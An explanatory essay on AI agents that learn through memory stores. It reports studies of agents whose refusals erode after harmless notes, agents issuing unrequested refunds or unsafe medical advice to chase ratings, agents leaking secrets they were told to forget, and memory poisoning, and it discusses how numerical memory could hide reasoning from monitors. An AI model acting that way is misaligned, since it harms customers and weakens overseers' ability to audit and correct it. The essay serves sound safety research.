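Another note, meant to save a click, advised against opening an order's details when the total was already visible. When someone asked how much refund to expect, including shipping, the agent applied the note and quoted the visible total, when it should have opened the details to check what the total covered.

The auditor judges a note by its content and apparent purpose. The model may respond to anything it has learned to associate with such sentences from an enormous amount of text. Freezing the weights doesn't prevent this, because they already contain those associations and the note can trigger them. The auditor may read an old ticket as a record of what happened, while the model treats it as an example of what to do next.

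An auditor therefore has to test notes with the model that will use them, including on tasks the notes don't mention. The effect Δ of the refund line might be large for complaints about late parcels and for requests to cancel an account. Reading the line still gives the auditor an idea of where to look, a considerable advantage over an adapter.

### Auditing months of records

An agent that handles 50 conversations a day and writes one record for each will have 9,000 records after six months. At 100 words per record, that makes 900,000 words, which would take 60 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If the software loads three records at a time, there are about 121 billion possible combinations, too many to test, although it would never retrieve most of them.

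Other models can read the store, but someone has to check how well they read it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model's written reasoning is understandable. Evaluators set up a situation with a hidden fact they know, such as whether they altered the prompt, and ask a reader to work it out from the reasoning. The reader is usually another language model, because people are slow. The same test would work for a memory store. The shop could plant a refund habit through several hundred invented tickets and see whether the auditing model finds it. If the model misses it, a clean report on the real store is weak evidence that the store has no such habits.

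Evaluators also want to know before release how an agent will behave after six months of work. They could invent a memory bank of the right size and load it into the agent. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* discusses an argument by Alex Mallen that the causal chains of real use are harder to imitate than the size. The shop's agent might give one customer a generous refund in March, the customer might tell friends, and by May the agent might be recording a surge in refund requests and adjusting to it. To invent convincing records for May, an evaluator would have to know what this agent did in March and how people reacted.

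The alternative is to audit the agent periodically after release, with the memories it has accumulated. A separate store makes this easier, because the shop can copy the files and run the tests on the copy. But repeated audits are expensive when every customer's agent has its own history, and they reveal a problem only after it has developed. Companies may be tempted to test the agent without memories and hope the results still hold once it has them.

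### Testing the path instead of a snapshot

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators should study how an agent's behaviour develops. They describe an agent at any moment by its behavioural profile, meaning what it can do and what it tends to do, such as refusing harmful requests or telling the truth. Evaluators would map the profiles that an agent could plausibly reach and forecast how a particular agent's profile will change as it learns.

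Evaluators would run many copies of the agent through long series of sessions in a sandbox, a controlled test environment, to map how the agent could change. Some sessions would follow a script. In others, simulated users would react to what the agent did, which should reproduce some of the causal chains that an invented memory bank lacks. At regular intervals, the evaluators would switch off learning, test the agent, and switch learning back on. They would then train a second model on the results to predict an agent's future profile from its current state and upcoming tasks.

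This is mostly a proposal so far, and the forecasts could fail for two reasons. The first is chaos, as in the weather. If small differences between two agents grow exponentially, a difference d₀ becomes

d(t) = d₀ e^(λt)

after time t, where λ is the growth rate. Suppose differences double every week and a forecast becomes useless once the initial error has grown a thousandfold. The forecast then lasts about ten weeks. Measuring the agent's starting state a thousand times more precisely would buy only another ten.

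Agents can also settle into different stable patterns. An agent whose first few tickets include successful refunds might keep retrieving them and offering more, while an identical agent with different first customers might never start offering them. If one history in 200 leads to a harmful pattern, 100 independent sandbox runs will miss it about 61 percent of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). Sandbox runs can prove that a harmful pattern exists but not that none does, however many are run, and an attacker can search for the rare history that triggers one.

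Pacchiardi and colleagues answer that how often agents behave like this is an empirical question, and that developers can make agents more predictable by design. Developers might choose update rules that bring agents with different histories closer together, limit how much experience an agent accumulates, or pause learning when forecasts become unreliable. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat human-readable memory as a complement to these measures. An auditor who can read the store could notice the refunds piling up even if no forecast had predicted it.

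### What a store of numerical codes could hide

So far, the auditor has at least had text to read. A store of numerical codes would leave the auditor with no text, and could also let a model reason for a long time without anyone seeing its reasoning.

A language model runs through a fixed number of layers for each token of text it produces, so it can carry out only a limited chain of dependent steps per token. Longer reasoning has to go through the text, where people can read it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much a model can do between readable steps using opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything readable. For example, adding four numbers has a depth of two, because a computer can add two pairs at the same time and then add the results. The researchers calculate that Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has a depth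 of at most 11,662.

Text memories leave this figure unchanged. However many notes the model writes and rereads, each stretch of hidden computation ends in words. But if the model can save its internal numbers, load them again later and continue from there, the stretches join up. In a simplified case with n rounds of reading and writing, and depth D per round:

text store: opaque depth ≈ D

numerical store: opaque depth ≈ n × D

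After 1,000 rounds, Gemma 3 27B could have carried out a hidden chain of up to about 11.7 million steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the chain's possible depth unbounded because nothing in the model's design limits the number of rounds. Someone monitoring the model's written reasoning might see only the last part of that chain.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, using a stricter definition of "readable". They say that the longest chain of opaque memories determines the depth. They are somewhat less worried about such memories than about models that pass internal numbers directly from one reasoning step to the next, because the loop through a memory store is slower.

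However, Sheffield and colleagues' measure of depth can't settle the choice between a store and weight updates, because it counts weight changes that a model makes while working on a task but not ordinary training between tasks, which they regard as separate. An agent that retrains on its tickets every night could therefore have the same depth as one that keeps notes in a text file, even though nobody can read what it learned overnight. A low depth doesn't guarantee readable text either, because reasoning that becomes garbled during normal training still counts as language.

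Numerical stores may be less opaque than feared, because some codes correspond closely to known words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention the logit lens, a technique that translates a model's intermediate numbers into the tokens they most resemble. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) shows that a model's opaque depth can depend heavily on whether such translations work. DiffusionGemma, a Google DeepMind model, refines a block of text over up to 48 steps and passes numerical codes from each step to the next along with the draft. If nobody can interpret what it passes on, its opaque depth is roughly 48 times that of a comparable ordinary model. If people can interpret it, the ratio is about 1.1 (23,571 to 21,235).

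The lower figure assumes that the translation is accurate and complete enough. Sheffield and colleagues think work on reading such codes is worthwhile, but they doubt that it can fully replace readable reasoning and expect it to become less effective as models grow. For a memory store, the translation could be tested by having one person plant lessons and checking whether an auditor who has only the translated codes can find them.

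An auditor could read every word of a memory store without finding out what the agent had learned, even if the store consisted entirely of ordinary words. Sheffield and colleagues imagine a model that turns its internal numbers into long passages of text and back again at every step. If training rewards the text only for preserving the numbers, the words can become an arbitrary code, so the researchers don't count such text as readable. A memory store built this way would have the same problem.

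## Can a stored memory be corrected or deleted completely?

Suppose the customer asks the shop to forget her private code, 4417. The agent's weights have never changed, so an employee can delete the code from the memory file. But the agent has already been using the code for a week. It summarised the conversation in which she gave the code, then used the summary to plan a change to her delivery address, with the code as authorisation. When it carried out the plan, it left a note containing the code in a courier company's booking system. The customer had also asked which code the shop had on file, and the software cached the answer (saved it for reuse).

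These copies form a dependency graph, in which each arrow runs from something the agent read to something it then wrote:

her message → summary → plan → note at the courier company

her message → cached answer

Deleting her message leaves the other four items untouched. The shop can search its own systems for the summary, the plan and the cached answer, but only the courier company can delete the note.

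*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to remove information from models and agents, distinguishes three kinds of residue. Content residue is still readable, like the 4417 in the summary. Derivational residue lets someone reconstruct the information, for example if one note says the code starts with 44 and another says it ends with 17. Behavioural residue keeps influencing the agent's decisions. For example, the agent may have marked the customer as trusted after seeing the right code, and it may keep skipping her identity checks after the code is deleted. Searching the files for "4417" would find only the content residue.

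### Asking an agent to forget

Many users can't open the memory file and can only tell the agent to forget something. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. The test used 50 long series of generated conversations containing 135 requests to forget. Some requests concerned a single fact, others a category such as medical information, a period of time, or a conclusion the agent could draw from other facts. Each series had a control version with small talk in place of the requests. A memory system got credit for forgetting a fact only if the control version showed that the system had stored it.

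Xie and colleagues ran six memory systems with up to three language models each. No combination passed more than two of the 135 requests, and most passed none.

To pass, a system had to answer every question about the forgotten facts correctly, withstand five kinds of trick question, and still remember three unrelated facts. Even a system that got each of ten independent questions right 70 percent of the time would pass only about 3 percent of requests. But scores on the separate parts were also low. The best score for resisting trick questions, such as role play and guessing games, was 36 percent.

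Usually, a request to forget something left the existing records unchanged. A simple system that saves and searches past messages has no way to delete anything, so it saves the request as one more message. If a customer writes "please forget my code, 4417", the store gains an extra copy of the code. Another system, SimpleMem, condenses each stretch of conversation into notes once and never edits them.

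LangMem can delete memories, but with one model it also deleted information that nobody had asked it to forget, including a street address. It was more selective with another model. Xie and colleagues also tested models that had the whole history in the context window and no separate memory. One of these models often answered questions about unrelated facts with "I don't have that information."

### Deleting a record but not its copies

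Deleting the original record can still leave its information behind. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent can recover a secret after such a deletion. They put a private code into an agent's memory, had the software combine the stored records into a summary, and then deleted the record containing the code. A matched agent went through the same steps with a neutral message in place of the code. They then asked each agent for the code in one direct question.

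Rec is the share of agents that gave exactly the right code:

ΔRec = Rec_forget − Rec_clean

The "forget" agents received the code before the software deleted it, and the "clean" agents never received it. Subtracting the clean agents' rate rules out lucky guesses and background knowledge.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, ΔRec was 0.68 for 200 invented users and 0.64 for another 200 with unfamiliar kinds of codes and wording. None of the clean agents produced the code in either set. When the memory held only the original records and no summary, the agents recovered nothing after deletion.

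The experiment measured how often a small model repeated a line it could still read. The summary was the text of all the records joined together, so the code was certain to remain in it. The two-thirds figure is therefore not an estimate of how often real agents leak deleted information.

In a real agent, a language model writes the summary and may leave the code out. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* by hiding random strings such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in chat histories and having a model extract the key facts. After they deleted only the original text, they could still recover the string from the summaries in 21 percent of cases with Gemma 3 12B and 22 percent with GPT-4o-mini, about the same as with no deletion. A code that the agent needs for its work is probably more likely to end up in a summary than a random string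 that nobody mentions again.

Chen and colleagues then also treated the summaries in three ways. They rewrote them from the cleaned text, purged the string from every copy, or replaced it with a redaction mark. Each method reduced recovery to zero. Xu and colleagues give different figures for rewriting, 11 and 10 percent, so that result is less certain. The deletion test also used only 50 histories, and a method that fails 5 percent of the time could show no failures in a sample that small.

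Saleh and colleagues tested derivational residue with codes made up of a region, a word and a number. They used Qwen, Mistral and Phi-3 models, each with two sets of 104 invented users.

| What remained in the agent's memory | Exact code recovered |
|---|---|
| The complete code | 54–100% |
| All three parts in separate records, with a rule for combining them | 62–99% |
| Two of the three parts | 0% |
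| Nothing recorded as coming from the deleted source | 0% |

An agent can therefore reveal a code that no longer appears in its memory. When the number was missing, the agents couldn't give the full code but usually revealed the other two parts. Qwen recovered no codes from a separate set of profiles, which also split the code between records but didn't supply the parts and the rule as plainly.

The zero in the last row depends on provenance, meaning the software's list of the source records behind every summary. When someone deleted a record, the software removed each summary that listed it and rebuilt the summary from the remaining sources. Saleh and colleagues call this an idealised upper bound, because their benchmark tracks every link. If the shop's agent copied the code into an email without logging the link, this method couldn't find the copy. The secrets were also synthetic strings,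 which are easier to trace than an illness that someone has described in several ways.

They also found that a deletion test can appear to succeed when the secret is still there. In one version of the test, the scoring program looked for the answer in a different field from the one specified in the instructions. Mistral and Phi-3 both scored zero, but their unprocessed replies contained the code in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. An auditor at the shop should therefore search the whole reply for 4417.

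An agent that recovers a deleted code may also save it again. Of the 76 codes Qwen had recovered in one set, it repeated 64 in a new session when the software had not saved its answers, and all 76 when it had. The effect was smaller or absent in the other two models. A filter can block an exact copy of the code from entering the store again, but does not affect copies already there.

### Tracing what the agent wrote

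Most chatbots have no list of what each message influenced. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, describes a system called DeLLM that builds one as the conversation goes along. It treats a message m as having influenced every reply written with m in the context window, and also every later reply that drew on those:

Dep(m) = {m} ∪ Dep(m′) for every reply m′ whose context included m

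In Ohrimenko's example, a user says in message 1 that they live in Paris. The chatbot has that message in its context when it writes replies 2, 4 and 8, but not when it writes reply 6. Deleting message 1 therefore also deletes replies 2, 4 and 8. A search for messages matching "I live in Paris" would have found only messages 1 and 2, although replies 4 and 8 also reveal the location.

This rule can delete far too much. Chatbots normally see the latest exchange when they write a reply, so each reply depends on the one before it, and deleting one message would mean deleting everything after it. DeLLM avoids this by giving the model only the stored messages closest in meaning to the current question, up to a maximum of five.

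Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on 100 invented people, each of whom asked it to forget one fact. Its accuracy on questions about those facts fell from 100 to 2.5 percent, close to the 1 to 2 percent that a model with no memory gets by guessing. An ordinary chatbot with memory still answered at least 96 percent of the questions correctly after being told to forget the same facts. DeLLM remembered all the facts it was supposed to keep. Deleting every message with a similar meaning could match DeLLM's deletion rate, but in a test on 20 of the people, accuracy on the facts to be kept fell to 26 percent.

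The narrower context can reduce accuracy. On questions about long conversations between people, DeLLM got 79 percent right with one model and 69 percent with another, compared with 84 and 76 percent when the models were given the whole conversation. With a larger collection of longer facts, DeLLM did better than the models given everything.

The graph also has no arrows between the user's own messages. If someone says they live in Paris and later mentions running along the Seine, deleting the first message leaves the second in place. The graph doesn't help much with the refund habit either, because several hundred tickets contributed to it. Deleting one ticket would barely change the habit, and deleting everything connected to all of them would remove much of what the agent knows about its job.

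### Replaying the session without the secret

Deleting everything that followed from a message also removes some work that the agent would have done anyway. The shop would lose the whole plan to change the customer's address, including the new address. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) instead repeat the affected steps without the secret.

They describe a working agent by its state Rₜ after each step t. The state includes its summaries, its plans, and the numbers the model has saved from text it has already processed. Each state follows from the previous one and a new input oₜ:

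Rₜ = F(Rₜ₋₁, oₜ; θ)

If the code first appears at step τ, every earlier state is exactly what it would have been without the code. The software can go back to the state just before τ, take the code out of the input and run the later steps again. For a session of T steps, this takes

T − τ + 1

steps. If the customer gives her code at step 31 of 40, the agent repeats ten steps instead of all 40. Yao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method working from the saved states can reproduce the clean state exactly in fewer steps.

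The tests of the method used Llama-3.1-8B in 280 sessions based on three existing sets of tasks. In a separate test for behavioural residue, the user first ruled out a service provider and later withdrew the objection. The agent then had to choose between that provider and a very similar one.

| What the software did | Secret leaked during an ordinary task | Agent still avoided the provider |
|---|---|---|
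| Nothing | 86–100% | 100% |
| Deleted the stored record | 86–100% | 100% |
| Told the agent to forget | 0–72% | 100% |
| Removed the source but kept what the agent had derived from it | 39–94% | 80% |
| Replayed the affected steps | 0% | 32% |
| Restarted and reran the whole session | 0% | 32% |

An agent that had never been given the objection still picked the other provider 32 percent of the time, so a complete deletion should bring the rate to 32 percent. The agents that avoided the provider more often never mentioned the objection in their replies, so searching those replies would not have revealed the problem.

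Deleting the stored record made no difference because the session was still running, and its summary, plan and saved numbers all contained the secret. Closing the session would clear some of this, though not a summary that the software had saved for later. Telling the agent to forget mostly kept it from volunteering the secret. In a follow-up test, at least one of six probing questions got the agent to reveal the secret every time. It often did so when asked what it had been told to forget.

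Replay needed 133 tokens of new computation on average, while rerunning the whole session took 1,235, about nine times as many. But a restart that reuses the numbers saved before the secret arrived needs only 202. Reducing that to 133 depends on knowing which later steps had nothing to do with the secret, and Yao and colleagues gave their software that information. If every later step depends on the secret, replay needs as much computation as that restart.

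Replay can't take back an email or remove the note at the courier company. It also assumes that the user would have said the same things afterwards, which isn't always true. A customer who had never given her code might have had to prove her identity some other way, and the conversation would have gone differently.

### Correcting a memory

Suppose the customer wants to change her code to 9052 instead. In Xie and colleagues' tests, replacing a fact looked much easier than deleting it. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 62 percent of the time. But the old value was usually still in the store, and trick questions brought it back. That may not matter much for an old favourite restaurant, but an old security code could let a thief into the account.

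Correcting one memory can also require changing others. If the customer moves from Lyon to Oslo, the agent must change her address and also stop suggesting that she collect parcels from the Lyon branch. *STALE* (2026) tested agents on 400 situations in which new information implicitly conflicted with old memories. Agents sometimes identified a memory as out of date and used it anyway. They also tended to accept an outdated fact when a question was based on it, and had particular trouble when one change made several other memories invalid.

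Dependency links help here too. *PACMI* (2026) describes a system that follows the links from a replaced record, marks the records that depended on it as no longer valid, and keeps them as history. The Lyon address is still the right answer if someone asks where the customer lived last year.

Keeping old values also lets a system undo a mistaken correction. In an example from *MoM* (2026), an agent records a client's budget as $30,000, reads that it has risen to $50,000, and learns a week later that the increase was an error. A system that overwrote the first figure can't restore it. A system that keeps only a growing archive still has both figures, but has to work out which is current every time someone asks. *MoM* proposes storing a single current value for each item, with links to the values it replaced.

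But if a customer wants her code erased, the shop has to delete the old value from this history as well. If she instead changed the code because someone stole it, the shop might want to keep 4417 so that it can recognise the thief. The software therefore has to distinguish corrections from deletions, and "forget my old code" could mean either.

When two records conflict, the newer one may be wrong. In an example from *LatticeMind* (2026), one agent reads the official policy and writes that approvals follow a new procedure, while another trusts an outdated note and writes that the old procedure still applies. If the second agent writes last, a system that always uses the latest record will follow the wrong procedure. *LatticeMind* proposes making trusted facts easy to retrieve while keeping the weaker claims available for inspection.

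The agent shouldn't rely on its memory for the private code, since anyone could open a chat and claim that the code is now 9052. The shop could keep the code only in its account database and store an instruction in the agent's memory to "check the code in the database before changing an account". Correcting the code would then take one edit, and deleting it would leave fewer copies to find. The agent could still copy the code into a summary after looking it up, so the shop would have to filter summaries too.

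### What users can see and delete

Users of consumer assistants can manage some of these copies themselves. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users who want to remove a remembered fact to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which they first shared it, and to check the memory summary, other chats (including archived ones), uploaded files and connected apps. Deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it. OpenAI also warns that turning off saved memory doesn't delete existing memories. Changes can take time to spread, and the company may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

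Users who follow these instructions have to trace by hand which other stored items drew on the original information. A user who remembers telling ChatGPT about an illness in March may forget the travel plan from June that took it into account.

According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, users can view everything Claude remembers, topic by topic, and edit or delete any of it. But Claude can also search a user's earlier conversations, according to *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, so someone who wants to remove a fact completely may also need to delete the chat it came from.

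Ohrimenko tried the controls in three other assistants. ChatGPT repeated a fact after the user had asked it to forget it. Microsoft's Copilot removed a fact from its saved memories and said it wouldn't retain it, then referred to it again because it was still in the chat. Google's Gemini let the user delete individual prompts, but its earlier replies still revealed the information. These single examples show that the controls can fail, but not how often. Two of the failures happened because the original message was still in the conversation, which is a simpler problem than a forgotten summary.

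### What the law requires

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data in some cases, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data or when the person withdraws the consent it relied on. Exceptions include data that the organisation must keep by law. The shop could probably refuse to erase the code while it needs the code to protect an open account, but it would have a much weaker case once the customer closed the account. Article 16 also gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected.

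The regulation covers any information relating to an identifiable person, whatever its form. That includes the summary, the plan and the cached answer, and would include a note marking the customer as trusted. The agent learned the refund habit partly from her conversations, but the habit probably isn't her personal data if nothing in it can be traced back to her. Article 19 requires the shop to tell the courier company, which holds a copy of her data, about the erasure unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

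Trained models are harder to fit into these rules. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract people's data from it or obtain that data through ordinary questions. If a developer used personal data unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase the data or, in some cases, the model itself. Enforcement is still unsettled. Xu and colleagues note that Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but a court later set the decision aside after the company challenged it.

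If the shop had also trained an adapter on its tickets, it would have to remove ticket 4417 from both the adapter and the store. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Agents Truly Forget?* that an agent whose weights no longer hold a fact may still find it in its memory or look it up with a tool.

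## Does an agent stay safe when only its store changes?

The shop can delete a harmful record only after somebody notices the harm. An agent that learns by writing notes keeps the weights that hold its safety training, but it may still stop refusing requests it refused before. Several groups have given agents ordinary work, let them keep notes on it, and then given them harmful requests. The agents usually became less safe, although nobody had attacked them or changed their weights.

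### Notes from fixing bugs

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's own learning leads to unintended harm. They tested agents that learn through memory, models that learn through their weights, and agents that write their own tools or rearrange their own workflows.

In the main experiment on memory, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, worked on 50 real software bugs for three rounds and wrote down the strategies that had helped. It fixed 30 of the bugs with these notes, up from 23 without them.

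The researchers then gave the agent a standard set of 160 requests to write malware. Without its notes, the agent refused 159 (99.4 percent), and one attack succeeded (0.6 percent). With the notes in its context window, it refused 87 (54.4 percent), and 33 attacks succeeded (20.6 percent). In the other 40, it neither refused nor produced a successful attack, for instance because its code was incomplete.

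The prompt also changed to include a statement that the agent could learn from the strategies and memories of earlier successful tasks, so some of the drop may come from that encouragement and not from the notes themselves. Shao and colleagues also tried instead telling the agent that its memories were for reference only and that it must decide independently. It then refused 107 requests, and 21 attacks succeeded. The agent fixed as many bugs as before, but the warning restored less than a third of the lost refusals.

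### Agents that follow their ratings

Shao and colleagues also tested a habit much like the shop's refund habit. They wrote 40 cases, ten each in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent saw how often each possible action had succeeded, with three examples of success and three of failure, and then received a new request.

In one case, a customer only wanted to know the exchange policy, but the agent issued a refund because its records linked refunds to high ratings. In a medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing, because that kind of advice had rated well. Claude Sonnet 4 told a user with a gunshot wound to call emergency services, and explained that the danger outweighed the poor ratings such advice had received.

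On average, the seven models gave unsafe answers in 71.8 percent of cases, but they differed widely. In one run, GPT-5 gave 14 unsafe answers out of 40 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 39. Without the memory, no model gave an unsafe answer. The reference-only instruction reduced the average to 51.4 percent.

The no-memory control shows that the records caused the unsafe answers, but the researchers wrote those records to favour the wrong action, so the result doesn't measure how often such records would build up in practice. The customer-service prompt also defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90, so the agent was partly following instructions.

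Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with Qwen2.5-72B to see whether the habit would develop without a scripted history. Every ten rounds, they gave the agent ten test questions. Its safety stayed stable for 50 rounds, then collapsed at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between those two tests and received a high rating, after which it began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

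Each test had ten questions, so one answer moves the score by ten points, and the experiment covered only one simulated shop. Still, the agent would have passed a test at round 50, shortly before it became unsafe.

### Training the weights on harmless puzzles

To test weight updates, Shao and colleagues used Absolute Zero, a method in which one model alternately invents coding puzzles and solves them while a program checks the answers. They ran it for 200 steps on two Qwen models with 7 billion weights each, testing the models every ten steps on 400 harmful requests. Safety declined gradually over the run.

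They also tested four finished models that the method's inventors had released. The share of safe replies was 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points lower than before the self-training. For example, it fell from 64.0 to 59.5 percent in one of the smaller models.

The puzzles contained nothing harmful, so a filter on the training data would have removed nothing. One model's share of safe replies fell to 63.5 percent when the researchers rewarded it for solving puzzles, and to 52.25 percent when they trained it to imitate the correct solutions instead. They suspect that safety training is shallow and that almost any strong training on another skill can weaken it. This differs from emergent misalignment, in which researchers deliberately train a model on bad examples and it starts to misbehave in unrelated areas.

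Further safety training repaired some of the damage. The model that had fallen from 64.0 to 59.5 percent rose to 62.75 percent after training on 1,000 examples.

The malware requests are the closest thing to a common test of the two routes:

| How the agent learned | Model | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from fixing bugs | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Notes from coding exercises | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.3% | 11.9% |
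| Weights trained on its own puzzles | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Weights trained on its own puzzles | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 32.5% | 5.0% |

This table does not show that notes do more damage than training, because Shao and colleagues never ran both routes on the same model with the same experience. The models differ in size and in how well they refused to begin with. The largest lost 45 percentage points, but the smallest could have lost at most 31. Nobody knows how many rounds of note-taking equal 200 steps of training.

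The contrast between sudden and gradual decline is similarly weak because it compares ten customer-service questions with 400 harmful requests. The experiments do show that changing either the store or the weights can make an agent less safe without an attacker or any harmful material, and that freezing the weights doesn't prevent this.

### How harmless experience makes an agent less careful

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines why notes about fixing bugs make an agent more willing to write malware. Its lead author also led the experiments on whether agents follow their notes.

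The researchers gave seven models experience of harmless tasks, either on mock websites or in a simulated household, without changing their weights. They measured how often the agents carried out harmful tasks on three benchmarks. BrowserART has 100 harmful browser tasks, the web part of Agent-SafetyBench has 657 risky situations, and SafeAgentBench has 269 dangerous household instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful outcomes before and after the agents gained this experience.

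| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
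| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

Some of these changes are small enough to be due to chance, such as Claude's increase of six tasks on BrowserART. But all 21 comparisons went in the same direction, and chance is a poor explanation for that, even though the comparisons aren't fully independent because the models shared the same tests.

Zhao and colleagues then examined cases in which an agent behaved safely without the retrieved experience and unsafely with it. Often the experience contained a general procedure, such as opening a container and putting something inside. In other cases it described an action that is safe in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting something. They call the underlying problem execution bias. A store of completed tasks contains many examples of finishing a task and hardly any of stopping, so retrieving from it makes the agent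 more likely to act.

In a minority of cases, the agent had previously failed at the harmful task because it wrote its answer in the wrong format, and the experience showed it the right one. This accounted for 39 percent of the cases examined for Claude on household tasks, and 26.5 percent for GPT-4o. Those agents became more competent rather than less careful. Their earlier safety scores had partly reflected incompetence, which any kind of learning would remove, whether it changed a store or the weights.

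A longer prompt can also change a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the experience with extra system instructions of the same average length. On BrowserART, GPT-4o's rate of harmful outcomes was 37 percent without experience, 51 percent with it and 38 percent with the extra instructions. DeepSeek's rates were 48, 64 and 49 percent. Prompt length alone therefore explains little of the increase in either model.

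This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that agents did about as well when meaningless text replaced their condensed lessons, but the two experiments used different replacements. Nobody gave the agents irrelevant or scrambled records here, so it's still possible that any text presented as past experience makes an agent readier to act.

When Zhao and colleagues added records of GPT-4o refusing 50 harmful tasks, its rate of harmful outcomes rose much less than without them, but it also completed fewer harmless tasks. Records of it carrying out harmful tasks made it steadily less safe.

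In most runs, harmful outcomes became more frequent early on and stayed that way. In the longest run, of more than 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's rate of harmful outcomes rose from about 52 to over 55 percent. This small rise looks nothing like the collapse at round 60, so an auditor can't assume that memory-driven decline will be either sudden or slow.

### Why no single record looks wrong

Each of the shop's refund tickets records a reasonable decision, so an auditor who reads them one by one has no reason to delete any. Their effect comes from adding up. Suppose that without any tickets in its context, the agent offers a refund to one in ten customers with a minor complaint, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that each retrieved refund ticket doubles the odds:

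| Refund tickets retrieved | Odds of a refund | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 : 9 | 18% |
| 3 | 8 : 9 | 47% |
| 7 | 128 : 9 | 93% |

Real tickets overlap, so later ones would probably add less. But Zhao and colleagues saw the same general pattern. Their agents became less safe as they retrieved more records, even though each record was harmless. An auditor who tested one ticket at a time would find a modest effect and might reasonably dismiss it.

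Routine upkeep of the store can make an agent less safe. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how repeated summarising can strengthen a mild preference until the agent acts against what the user wanted. In the shop, "some customers with late parcels appreciated a refund" might become "customers with late parcels want refunds" and then "refund late parcels", even though each version looks like a fair summary of the one before.

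A full log of changes may not reveal the problem either. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out that the rule for choosing what to save may have changed. If the agent starts saving only its highest-rated tickets as good examples, the log will correctly record each of them but omit the tickets the agent no longer saves.

The best way to detect such a shift is to compare the agent with a copy that hasn't learned anything. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) does this with two copies of a personal assistant that has access to a fictional person's emails, calendar, finances and health records. One copy could change its written instructions, memory procedures or tools after ordinary tasks, and the other couldn't change anything. Both kept the same weights.

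The learning agents completed 47.2 percent of the later tasks, compared with 35.7 percent for the unchanged copies. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests. The unchanged copies failed none, partly because the researchers began with tests that the unchanged agent passed and then searched for versions that only the learning agent failed. Across all the versions tried during the search, the learning agents failed 1,105 times out of 3,435 (32 percent) and the unchanged agents 833 times (24 percent). These rates are a better guide to the size of the effect, though the search still favoured situations likely to cause trouble.

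Tools were the most dangerous thing for an agent to change. Agents that could revise their tools failed 56 percent of the safety tests, compared with 39 percent for those that could revise their instructions and 37 percent for those that could revise their memory procedures. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only when asked to, instead of by default. Anyone could read the code, but a reviewer might have taken the option for a convenience and missed the risk.

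Das and colleagues also built a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning before the agent sends an answer. On held-out examples from Kimi K2.5, it stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 percent of the failures that came from changed instructions or memory, but only 55 percent of those that came from tools, because the reasoning could look harmless even when the tool caused harm.

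### When someone else writes the memory

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is trying to corrupt the agent. Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful text into an agent's store so that it affects what the agent does later. The text might arrive in an email, on a web page or in the output of a tool. If the agent saves it, a later session will load it as existing knowledge.

A store makes this kind of attack last longer. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that a misleading message to an agent without lasting memory affects one session, and a reset removes it. If an agent has saved the message, it remains after the session closes. The attacker doesn't need to come back, and the message may eventually affect a customer who had nothing to do with the original conversation.

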